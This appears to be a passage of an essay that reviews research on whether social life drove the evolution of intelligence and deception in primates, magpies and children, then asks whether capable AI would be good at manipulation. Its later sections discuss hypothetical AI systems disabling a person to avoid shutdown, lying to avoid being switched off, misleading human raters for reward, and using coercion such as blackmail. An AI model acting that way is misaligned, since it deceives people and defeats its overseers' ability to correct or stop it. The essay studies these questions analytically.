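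Reader and colleagues also ran an analysis that included diet and group size. When they corrected for shared ancestry, they found a second component that linked more deception with larger groups and less fruit in the diet. They considered calling this a separate "Machiavellian" component of intelligence but decided against it, because deception also loaded on the main component and the second one did not appear in their other analyses.

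The common factor probably reflects more than what observers choose to report. Species with higher scores also did better in laboratory tests (r² = 0.36 in 18 species), and the pattern remained when Reader and colleagues left out the great apes, whose clever behaviour observers might be most inclined to report. Still, a few kinds of primate have a lot of influence on counts like these. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys account for 96% of the cases of primate tool use in an earlier collection.

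Group size had no clear relationship with the common factor (r² = 0.04, p = 0.12) or with laboratory performance. It correlated with deception (r = 0.30), although Byrne and Corp found no significant effect of group size on deception. The general version of the hypothesis predicts the common factor, but not the lack of a clear link with group size. Either group size is a poor measure of social demands, as the brain studies also suggest, or something other than social life raised all five abilities together.

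### What a common factor can show

In people, scores on different mental tests also correlate, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. It typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores. The correlations alone cannot show that all the tests draw on a single ability.

Suppose each of the five behaviours that Reader and colleagues counted depends equally on ten out of fifteen unrelated abilities, such as patience, sharp eyesight and nimble fingers. We can distribute the abilities so that any two behaviours have six in common but no ability contributes to all five. Any two behaviours will then correlate at 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, which is also the average correlation in the primate data. The main component will account for

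(1 + 4 × 0.6) ÷ 5 = 68%

of the variation, even though the example contains no general intelligence at all.

Social and technical skills could have evolved together across species and still be separate abilities, just as a lineage that needed both strong jaws and sharp eyes might evolve both. Reader and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but their results do count against the extreme view that each mental ability evolved independently of the rest.

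In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) find the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but they call for further tests of whether the statistical factor represents general intelligence, particularly in primates.

### Toddlers against apes

If people differ from apes only in having more general intelligence, they should outperform apes by about as much on social tasks as on physical ones. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. They chose children who could talk but were years away from reading and school arithmetic.

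Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. In the physical tasks, they had to track a hidden reward as it moved, choose the larger of two amounts, or use a noise to work out which container held something. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution someone had demonstrated, understand or produce gestures, follow a person's gaze, and recognise what a person was trying and failing to do. The table shows the average percentage of correct responses.

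| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children did no better than chimpanzees on physical tasks but far better than both ape species on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues explain this with the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which says that humans evolved special skills for learning from others and exchanging knowledge with them. Children use these skills to learn the tools, language and mathematics of their culture, and only later surpass apes in physical reasoning too. On this account, social skill is distinct from general ability, but people acquire much of their general ability through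 it.

The size of the social gap depends heavily on one task, social learning, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's average would be 68.5% and the chimpanzees' 48.5%, so the gap would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. A gap would remain because the children also did better on four of the other five social tasks. On the fifth, pointing to a cup to ask for a hidden reward, all three species scored between 72% and 74%.

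Chimpanzees and children had equal physical scores overall, but they differed on individual tasks. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to get a reward (74% against 23%), while children were better at inferring from a noise where a reward was (85% against 61%). Herrmann and colleagues therefore consider another explanation, that humans are especially good at understanding causes they cannot see, including other people's thoughts. They suspect that even this ability evolved first for understanding people.

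The apes may also have been at a disadvantage because a human tested them, and most of the social tasks required them to learn from or communicate with that human. Chimpanzees have often shown more understanding when competing for food. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the children were shyer than the apes, and that shyness did not predict social scores in any of the species. Nervousness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but even a bold ape could find human gestures harder to read than a child does. The battery also included no task in which one participant had to outwit another, so we can learn little from it about manipulation.

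Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave the same battery to monkeys, and Herrmann and colleagues gave a similar one to bonobos. The bonobo study, *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, compared two species whose ancestors separated only about two million years ago. Chimpanzees use many tools in the wild, whereas bonobos use few but are more tolerant of one another around food. The chimpanzees did better on tasks involving tools and physical causes, and the bonobos did better on theory of mind. A species can therefore have stronger social skills but weaker technical skills than a close relative.

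A common factor across species also need not appear among individuals of one species. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2010 reanalysis of the battery by Herrmann and colleagues. Among chimpanzees, skill at tracking hidden rewards formed one group of abilities, while quantities, causality and communication formed another. Among children, spatial, physical and social skills formed three separate groups. The battery therefore gave no sign of a single general factor in either species, and social skills formed a separate group only in the children.

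### Magpies in large groups

Comparisons between species cannot show whether social life makes an individual cleverer. In *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018) looked for this effect within one species, the Australian magpie, which lives in stable territorial groups. They tested 56 wild adults from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds.

Magpies from larger groups did better on every task in a series of tests, although none of the tasks involved another magpie. A bird first had to get cheese out of a transparent tube by going round to an open end instead of pecking at the wall. It then had to learn which of two shades of lid covered the cheese, and relearn this when the researchers switched the shades. Finally, it had to remember which of eight wells had contained cheese. A common factor accounted for 64.6% of the variation in scores,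 and group size was also the best predictor of a bird's score on that factor.

The general version of the hypothesis predicts this sort of link, but the link probably developed during the birds' lives. Young magpies' scores were unrelated to group size 100 days after they left the nest. A link appeared at 200 and 300 days, although by then Ashton and colleagues had scores for only 15 and 10 birds. More than 82% of chicks have a father from outside the group, so large and small groups are unlikely to differ much in their genes. Growing up in a large group may train a magpie's mind without any evolution taking place.

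Natural selection can favor intelligence only if cleverer birds leave more offspring. Among 22 females, those with higher scores hatched more clutches and raised more young to independence, regardless of group size. This supports Humphrey's view that intelligence helps animals reproduce, but not his claim that it does so through social success. The cleverer females may have found better food for their chicks.

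Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, suggests that birds from larger groups may have been hungrier rather than cleverer. A magpie that faces more competition for food might concentrate harder on a task rewarded with cheese. Ashton and colleagues had found that body mass, foraging success and how quickly the birds approached the tasks did not explain the result. Smulders considers these measures too indirect and would have liked to know how much each bird ate when food was unlimited. He also points out that females with higher scores tended to bring their chicks more food (r = 0.53), although with only 11 females this could be chance (p = 0.09). His objection is reasonable and applies to most tests that reward animals with food.

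Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024) later retested the same population with new versions of the colour task, with mixed results, in *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*. Among 33 birds whose groups had stayed about the same size for four years, those in larger groups again learned faster (p = 0.04). In a wider analysis of 47 birds, aggression predicted performance better than group size did. Birds that were often the target of aggression in the breeding season learned faster, but birds involved in aggression with many different companions learned more slowly. Speechley and colleagues suggest that frequent victims have more need to learn the signs of an attack.

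*Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* reports a link between group size and cognitive performance at 300 days but not at 200. The number of companions that directed aggression at a fledgling, or whose calls it answered, predicted its score better than group size did. Encounters with outsiders seem to matter less. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2026) found that adults who met other groups or other species more often did no better on cognitive tasks (*Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*).

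These studies make the original finding more credible but are not independent replications, because they come from one population and largely the same research team. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) reports mostly positive evidence from other animals. But several of the studies it reviews compared animals raised in groups with animals raised alone. Isolation is stressful for a social animal and may impair its learning, so these comparisons don't necessarily show that company improves learning.

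The magpies' "general" factor may also be narrower than it looked. In 2024, Blackburn and colleagues added a social task in which a bird searched for cheese after watching a person put it in one of eight wells. Among 36 birds, three physical tasks loaded strongly on the main component (0.63 to 0.79), but the social task did not (0.29). The social task dominated a second component, which they interpret as tentative evidence that physical and social abilities are separate.

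That interpretation depends on a single task, in which the only social element was watching a human. The second component had an eigenvalue, a measure of its strength, of 1.017. A task unrelated to the others would produce a component with an eigenvalue of 1. The result shows that this task had little in common with the rest, but not that magpies have a distinct social ability.

### Byrne's technical alternative

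Byrne doubts that social life explains the most striking difference in primate intelligence, which is between apes and monkeys. If it did, apes should face greater social demands than monkeys, yet several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape. Group size doesn't explain theory of mind any better. Byrne accepts evidence for some form of theory of mind in great apes and in some crows and parrots, but few birds form lasting groups larger than a pair.

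Defenders of the hypothesis have replied that group size underestimates the demands of "fission–fusion" societies, whose members split into parties and come together again. Chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins all live this way, and a chimpanzee must keep track of companions it has not seen for days. But spider monkeys also live in fission–fusion societies and have shown no sign of theory of mind, while gorillas live in cohesive groups and seem to have the usual mental abilities of great apes. Byrne adds that one could just as easily argue that reading minds is most useful in a cohesive group, where companions are always present. Fission–fusion living is therefore not a strong explanation, because the same reasoning could be used to predict the opposite result.

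Byrne's alternative starts from apes' skill at obtaining and preparing food. To learn a complicated technique by watching, an ape must break a stream of movements into parts and see how they fit together. He thinks this ability, which he calls behaviour parsing, also helps apes understand what companions are doing and pass some tests of theory of mind. If he is right, social insight in apes is partly a by-product of technical learning, the reverse of what Humphrey proposed.

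The evidence for this alternative is mixed. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that they did about as well as apes overall. Chimpanzees outperformed the macaques only on spatial tasks and tool use. That fits Byrne's view that technical skill sets apes apart, but it makes the gap between apes and monkeys look smaller than he suggests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that eight hand-raised ravens did about as well on social tasks as on physical ones, so an animal can be good at both without an ape's hands.

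The technical and cultural explanations overlap, since both give a central role to learning from others. It is hard to say whether an ape that learns to prepare food by watching its mother is using a social skill or a technical one. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tried to isolate the effect of having others to learn from in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so their ancestors had more opportunities to learn from others. When the researchers tested both species in zoos, where conditions were similar, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems and controlling their impulses.

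The result supports the cultural explanation, because orangutans with more teachers seem to have evolved into better problem-solvers even when working alone. But it comes from only two species, and any other difference between Sumatra and Borneo, such as the supply of fruit, could explain the result.

### Wanting to manipulate people and being good at it

We can ask whether the cleverest people are also the most manipulative. Psychologists usually measure Machiavellianism with a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether it is wise to flatter important people. In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues reviewed how intelligence relates to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, the three traits known as the Dark Triad.

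O'Boyle and colleagues tested two opposite ideas about intelligence and manipulation. Clever people might be more manipulative because they are more likely to get away with it, or less able people might manipulate others because they cannot succeed in other ways. Across 48 independent samples, the researchers found no consistent relationship between general mental ability and Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy.

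People who score high on Machiavellianism do not seem to be unusually good at working out what others think or feel either. Tünde Paal and Tamás Bereczkei found no significant correlation between Machiavellianism and theory of mind in 2007, and Minna Lyons and colleagues reported in 2010 that more Machiavellian people did worse on theory of mind tests.

These findings concern people's willingness to manipulate others, not their skill at it, so they don't refute the idea that intelligence evolved for manipulation. A questionnaire about flattery measures what people approve of, or will admit to approving of. A person can understand others very well without wanting to exploit them, or be eager to exploit them but bad at it. A cold and cynical person may also be poor at the friendly side of Machiavellian intelligence.

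In 2012, Gordon Wright, Christopher Berry and Geoffrey Bird used a competitive game to measure how often people's lies succeed. Players made true or false statements and judged each other's honesty. Those who were good at spotting lies were also good at telling them, but neither skill was related to intelligence or to emotional ability. The researchers suggest that people differ in a general ability for deception. One laboratory game is a narrow basis for that conclusion, since lies in ordinary life may require planning over weeks and knowledge of a particular victim. Still, the game is more relevant than personality questionnaires to whether skill at deceiving goes with intelligence, because it measures that skill directly.

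### How children learn to lie

Children are useful for studying this question because most begin to lie during the preschool years, while their understanding of minds and their self-control are also developing. A convincing lie seems to require both, because the child must recognise that another person can believe something false and must hold back the truth while saying something else.

Jennifer Lee and Kana Imuta's 2021 meta-analysis found that children with a better theory of mind tend to lie more, but the association is modest. Age could explain part of this link, since older children are better at most things. Following the same children over time helps. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, testing 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of nearly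 four.

Children with better inhibitory control at one test had made more progress in lying by the next. So had children who better understood that people can want different things, or that someone who has not looked in a box does not know what is in it. Neither understanding false belief nor working memory predicted later lying. Even if a lie is an attempt to create a false belief, a child can hide a misdeed successfully by knowing only that the adult did not see it, much as a chimpanzee can compete for food by knowing what its rival has not seen.

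Understanding false beliefs may matter more for lies that are harder to maintain. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes studies that give children a chance to cheat in a game and then ask whether they did. In one set of results, telling a lie was associated with understanding that a person can have a false belief, while keeping the story consistent was associated with the more advanced ability to understand that one person can be wrong about what another thinks. For example, a child who claims not to have peeked at a toy must also avoid naming it when asked to guess what it is. However, results across these studies are mixed.

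Another study found that preschoolers with a better theory of mind were less likely to cheat in a guessing game. Understanding minds can make a child better at lying without making them more eager to break rules. A child can also use that understanding to help others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, tested 109 children aged three to five in a version of hide-and-seek where a lie would help somebody else win. Children with a better understanding of false belief told more of these lies.

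Correlations don't establish whether understanding minds causes lying, so Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tried training children to understand minds. Their 2015 study, *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, began with three-year-olds who did not deceive an opponent in a hiding game, even though telling the truth meant losing a treat. Some of the children then received training about what people think and know, and others about physical concepts.

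The children who had learned about minds began to deceive consistently, and were still doing so more than a month later. Those who had learned about physical concepts were much less likely to lie. Both groups received training and only its content differed, so this is better evidence than a correlation. Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees needed many rewarded trials, whereas these children applied what they had learned about minds to deception. But the experiment does not show that theory of mind makes children want to deceive, because the game already gave every child a reason to lie. The training may have taught some of them how to do it.

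Ding and colleagues reversed the experiment in *Learning to Deceive Has Cognitive Benefits* (2018). Over four days, they used a hiding game to teach deception to young children who did not yet deceive. These children then did better than a comparison group on tests of theory of mind and of executive function, the set of skills that includes self-control and working memory. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since children who lied more at one test later better understood how beliefs affect emotions.

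The 2018 experiment is fairly direct evidence that practice at outwitting others can improve a child's mental skills, but it is a limited test of general intelligence because it measured skills that the game itself exercises. A child who points to the wrong cup must resist pointing to the right one and think about what the opponent will believe. To show a broader benefit, researchers would need to find that children who practise the game also get better at something like the noise task or the stick task in Herrmann and colleagues' battery. An improvement within one child's life also does not show that social life selected for intelligence during evolution, as Humphrey's hypothesis claims.

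*The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* treats theory of mind as necessary for all dishonesty. This is probably right about elaborate lies but too strong for deception in general. Monkeys give false alarms that bring them food, though there is no good evidence that they understand belief, and Zhao and colleagues could not predict children's progress in lying from the children's understanding of belief.

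### Shared and separate skills

Learning and memory are the abilities that manipulation most clearly shares with other kinds of problem-solving. An animal that learns quickly which action brings food can also learn quickly which action makes a companion leave the food. This overlap would be enough to explain why deception and tool use tend to occur in the same species, and it fits Byrne's account of how primates come to deceive.

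Self-control seems to be partly shared between social skill and general intelligence. A magpie needs it to go round the transparent tube, and a child needs it to hold back the truth. However, Herrmann and colleagues found that children and apes with better inhibitory control did better on the physical tasks but not the social ones. Self-control may therefore help with lying, which requires suppressing an obvious response, but not much with following a gaze or understanding a gesture.

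Understanding other minds, communicating and learning from others are easier to separate from other abilities. Two-year-old children are much better than chimpanzees at these skills but no better at physical reasoning, and bonobos and chimpanzees have opposite strengths in the two areas. The special version of the hypothesis therefore describes humans better than it describes primates as a whole, whose social and technical skills have mostly evolved together.

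The desire to manipulate has no consistent relationship with intelligence, and people who have more of it are no better at understanding others. A more capable mind can learn to deceive more easily, but whether it does so also depends on its goals and on whether deception would serve them.

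## Does a shared origin in evolution mean that capable AI will be good at manipulation?

Learning quickly and remembering well help an animal with food as well as with companions. It is tempting to extend this overlap to machines. AI companies want systems that can do open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance what the answer will look like. If people do research with an intelligence that evolved for outwitting each other, then anyone who builds a machine researcher may also be building a skilled manipulator. The argument has three steps:

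1. Human general intelligence evolved mainly because it helped people to manoeuvre socially.
2. The same mental machinery therefore serves both social manoeuvring and other hard problems, including science.
3. An AI system able to do open-ended research will therefore also be able to deceive and manipulate.

This conclusion is only about ability. A system could be able to deceive people but never have a reason to, so whether it would have a motive must be argued separately.

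### Was social life the main cause?

The argument's first step, that social rivalry drove the evolution of primate intelligence, is uncertain. In simulations, rivalry can lead to larger brains, but so can joint hunting and accumulated knowledge. Across primates, group size poorly predicts both brain size and general cognitive ability.

*The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) starts from a puzzle much like Humphrey's. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that abstract intelligence was useless to ancestral humans and that only intelligent design could explain it. Pinker argues that humans evolved to live by knowledge. They worked out how to trap animals and remove poisons from plants, and they shared what they learned. Companions matter on this account, but intelligence also evolved for reasoning about the physical world, so that ability is not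 a by-product of politics.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, holds that natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals in tribal politics, and that the same kind of brain later took people to the Moon. He uses the example to argue that selection on a narrow set of problems can produce abilities that extend far beyond them. If so, training an AI system intensively on mathematics or programming might also give it abilities that nobody trained it for.

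Yudkowsky's example of the Moon landing shows that a brain capable of tribal politics can also learn rocketry. But inferring that capable AI will be good at manipulation requires the reverse claim, that anything capable of rocketry can also handle tribal politics, and the example doesn't show that.

### Humphrey's two views of science

A shared origin in evolution does not mean that capable AI will be good at manipulation, because abilities can evolve together and still be separate. Social life might have favoured a good memory, self-control and an understanding of other minds without making them a single ability.

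Humphrey nevertheless believed in a common mechanism. He thought that social intelligence first dealt with personal relationships, then produced the kinship systems, myths and religions of early societies, and that "essentially the same intelligence" created philosophy and science. He argued that civilisation has been too brief to have had any important effect on human evolution.

Humphrey also proposed a way to test this. An animal would have to reach a goal by dealing with a partner, perhaps a computer-controlled "social robot", whose behaviour kept changing, partly in response to the animal's own. If he was right, this test of social skill would also be a test of high-level intelligence. The closest evidence from humans is discouraging for his idea, because people's success at lying in a laboratory game was unrelated to their intelligence.

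In the last part of his paper, Humphrey makes the shared mechanism look less useful for science. People who are used to dealing with companions expect everything else to respond to them too, so they pray for rain or bargain with nature through sacrifice. A roulette player who has lost repeatedly on red keeps betting on it, as if the wheel would eventually give in. In experiments by the psychologist Peter Wason, people asked to discover a mathematical rule typically tried to substitute one of their own, and one of them protested that "Rules are relative". Humphrey argues that classical scientific method arose in large part because thinkers trained themselves to give up this style of reasoning.

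Humphrey suspected that many discoveries, from agriculture to chemistry, began when people misapplied social intelligence and got lucky. For example, treating plants a little like companions works quite well, because a gardener adjusts to how the plants grow and their growth depends on the gardener's care.

If science is social intelligence put to a new use, a good scientist already has much of what a manipulator needs. But if science requires people to restrain their social habits of thought, a mind that never had those habits might find science easier. We can reconcile these two views by separating the ability to reason several steps ahead, which scientists use, from the expectation that the world will respond as a person would, which they restrain.

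The two activities then share something quite general, which does not include knowledge of people. Humphrey's own comparison with chess illustrates this. Chess programs look ahead through moves and replies far better than any human, but they contain no information about how to flatter or frighten people.

### Do machines need the same machinery?

Even if human brains used one mechanism for both tasks, engineers might build a researcher another way. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related point in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed generations of aircraft and keep the ones that flew best.

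The analogy that Byrnes rejects has three parts. An automated search finds the algorithm that does the thinking, the search does most of the design work, and the algorithm it finds can then think and learn without further help from the search. Evolution produced the human brain in this way. Byrnes expects engineers to write the learning algorithm themselves, so he prefers a different comparison:

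| Human | AI system |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code that engineers write |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained system behaves |

Engineers play the role in designing AI that evolution played in designing the brain, and they can copy part of the brain's design and leave out the rest. Byrnes thinks they might write something like the learning algorithm of the human neocortex but supply a reward they choose themselves. Such a system could learn as well as a person without having a person's social drives.

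Today's language models fit this comparison only partly. Engineers wrote the models' learning procedure but not the skills the models acquire, and they often cannot explain how those skills work. We therefore have to ask what each kind of training favours.

| | Primate evolution | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it favours | Traits that leave more surviving offspring | Accurate prediction of text | Behaviour that earns reward, such as a correct answer or a high rating |
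| Rivals | Members of the same breeding population, who improve too | None | None in many tasks; copies of the model in self-play |
| Repeated encounters | Years with the same companions | None | Only if the designers include them |
| Cost of more capacity | Energy and risk to the animal | Computer chips and electricity, at the developer's expense | The same |
| Source of drives | Inherited rewards and punishments, shaped by learning | Patterns in what people wrote | The reward, acting on what pretraining left behind |

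Pretraining has no equivalent of Humphrey's ratchet, since a page of text does not become harder to predict when the model improves. The same is true of reinforcement learning on a fixed set of mathematics problems.

Self-play is closer to primate life, since the opponent improves along with the player. Training on human ratings is an intermediate case. If a rater cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both equally, so a model can earn reward by misleading the rater.

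Humphrey's argument is also weaker when applied to AI, because it assumed that evolution would not give animals more intelligence than they needed to survive and reproduce. A developer will pay for a larger model if it writes good software or finds new drugs, so we cannot infer from a machine's intelligence that skill at manipulation helped justify the expense.

### Pope's case against the analogy

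Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects more broadly to drawing lessons about AI from evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become much more capable across many fields and the methods that kept them safe stop working. People who expect it often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously and very quickly by evolutionary standards.

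Pope explains that growth by a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it has learned disappears when it dies, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a generation of 20 years, that makes about

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates,

while evolution makes one. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. Human abilities took off once people could pass on enough of what they knew.

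AI developers have no such untapped capacity, because they already use most of their computing power for learning. Pope argues that to repeat what happened in human evolution, they would have to create a learner inside the main training process, give it billions of times more resources than that process, and let it run without supervision. Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution to other carmakers trying to learn from a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, when its mistake has no bearing on their cars.

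The calculation also weakens Yudkowsky's example, since getting people to the Moon depended heavily on culture. But culture can only pass on what somebody has discovered. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Byrnes points out that humans invented language, science and industry with the same brain design they had in Pleistocene Africa, and that nobody supplied them with the answers. So the brain must have been capable of learning much that it had not evolved to learn.

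Pope was writing about the speed of progress, not manipulation, but the rule behind his argument is a good one. If we know what caused an evolutionary result, and that cause is absent from AI training, the result should not influence our forecast. Pretraining lacks rivalry among companions who keep adapting to each other. By the same rule, we should take the analogy more seriously when developers train models against improving opponents or reward them for winning people over.

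### Learning manipulation from text

Language models have a more direct connection to social evolution because people wrote most of their training text. Keeping track of what each side knows and wants helps a model predict the next line of a negotiation, and representing both the truth and what the victim believes helps it predict a swindler's next letter. A model could therefore acquire skills that evolved in people without itself going through the selection that produced them.

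Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) develop this idea in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, starting from the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to each other in four basic ways: by sharing within a group, by ranking, by taking equal turns or shares, and by trading at a price. All four appear in text, including in their harsher forms. Blackmail, for example, combines the coercion of an unequal relationship with the logic of a sale, because the blackmailer names a price for keeping quiet. Sornette and colleagues place it on a continuum with ultimatums, debt traps and treaties that strong countries impose on weak ones.

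Sornette and colleagues expect a model to use coercion mainly when its situation resembles those in which people have used it, such as when the stakes are high and there are few ways out. They do not conclude that a model will usually behave like a blackmailer, and they stress that a model can represent a strategy without using it. Most human text records people cooperating, so models tend to be helpful by default, and training on human feedback strengthens this tendency.

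This account of where the ability comes from is plausible but mostly conceptual. It needs experimental evidence for its claim that later training can suppress coercive strategies but cannot remove them without badly distorting what the model has learned about society. We also cannot infer from it how skilled a model will be. A model trained on many accounts of fraud may be able to write a convincing villain but fail to deceive a particular person over several weeks.

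Suppose a developer trained a system only on mathematics, physics and chemistry, with no novels, letters or court records, and it became an excellent researcher. If the argument from shared origin is right, and research and manipulation depend on the same machinery, the system should already be good at manipulation. It should be bad at manipulation if models instead learn the skill from text about people.

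Such a system might not stay bad at manipulation. A good researcher can investigate unfamiliar subjects, including people. With enough opportunity to observe people and see how they respond, the system could learn what persuades them. This supports a weaker version of the third step that doesn't depend on any claim about primates: an AI system that can do open-ended research could probably learn to manipulate people if it had the necessary data and practice.

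### Does the drive to dominate come from social life?

The best-known published dispute is over whether intelligent AI would want to dominate. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in primate history. In their view, intelligence helped our ancestors gain rank, but it does not by itself create a wish to rule others, any more than horns do. Because AI systems did not go through natural selection, they have not needed a survival instinct.

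Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and they draw their evidence from other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males, who are presumably no cleverer, often fight for dominance. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance at all. The finding that manipulative people are no more intelligent than others fits this view. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on evolution and AI, also notes that two equally clever beings can have completely different aims, or none.

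LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange with other researchers that followed. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining power, because these help with almost any goal.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that would switch that person off first. Russell said the robot would press the button without hatred or a survival instinct, with "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

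A short calculation shows what the two sides disagreed about. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person switches the robot off with probability p. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button, it is certain to get 1, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero.

Zador replied that people would retaliate, and LeCun that designers would include safeguards. If retaliation stops the robot with probability r, and the designers subtract a penalty h for harming anyone, pressing the button brings

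1 − r − h,

which is worse than leaving the person alone whenever r + h is greater than p. If there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off, a penalty worth 2% of a coffee is enough to protect them.

Russell is therefore right that a dangerous motive does not require an evolved drive, and LeCun is right that a small safeguard removes that motive in this example. But a safeguard covers only the behaviour its designers anticipated. Suppose the robot could also avoid being switched off by lying about what it was doing, and its designers had penalised violence but not lying. If the robot ran no risk of being caught, lying would be its best choice for any p above zero. It would then have a reason to deceive, though only if it already had the ability.

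LeCun thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out such safeguards, and that they could correct an objective when problems appeared. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought this proved the opposite, because a powerful company had started with the wrong objective.

LeCun also argued that intermediate goals must be weaker than built-in drives, or else unsocial animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. This argument is less convincing because an animal that lives alone has little to gain from dominating others, so we would not expect it to try even if it reasoned perfectly about how to achieve its goals.

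The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, concluded that the debate depended on whether people can give machines the right values, and said it was "not clear we can for sure". He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success while Russell would not. Bengio also worried that more intelligent agents find it easier to exploit gaps in their instructions, and that their mistakes do more damage and leave less time for correction. Ability therefore matters to the argument about motive, because the same flaw in an objective becomes more dangerous as the system gets better at exploiting it.

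Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, later complained in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that training produces such a policy. The criticism is fair, because Russell gave an example in which power-seeking is best and Zador gave reasons to think such examples are rare, but neither could say how often real training resembles such examples.

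LeCun has since written that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate", in posts quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*. This is a stronger claim than the one in the 2019 article. The absence of evolution might explain why a machine has no urge to dominate, but somebody would have to build in an urge to submit.

### The restraint that social life produced

Byrnes draws nearly the opposite lesson from social evolution. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he proposes that human brains have an innate "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when others think well of them. Imagining the approval of a friend or someone they admire has the same effect, so people take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching. On this view, social life made humans good at exploiting each other but also gave them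 a reason not to.

An AI system without this reward could still be harmful. Byrnes argues that, in practice, AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that produce a desired result. He thinks the second approach is ruthless by default, because the search uses any means that works. For example, penalizing a system whenever somebody catches it lying gives it a reason to avoid getting caught rather than a reason to be honest.

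He believes language models got most of their abilities by imitation and picked up some of the effects of Approval Reward the same way. But he expects superintelligent AI to depend on goal-directed search, whether or not developers build it from language models, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to give such a system the equivalent of human social instincts.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who finds it reassuring that machines did not evolve. A machine without a social past lacks both the drive for rank and the wish for approval, and it is not obvious which absence matters more. The claim that search is ruthless by default is less secure. A reader of Byrnes's post objected that a model that begins by imitating people might keep humanlike goals as further training makes it more goal-directed. Whether it does depends on how much of the earlier learning survives, and we can't learn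 that from evolution.

Another evolutionary argument about motive is that natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet people use contraception, so an AI system may likewise not pursue what its training rewarded. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, so people cannot have failed to adopt them. Pope makes the more damaging objection that brains learn afresh in each lifetime, so ancient and modern people are the products of two different training runs, not one trained system that began to misbehave when its surroundings changed.

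### Selection among AI systems

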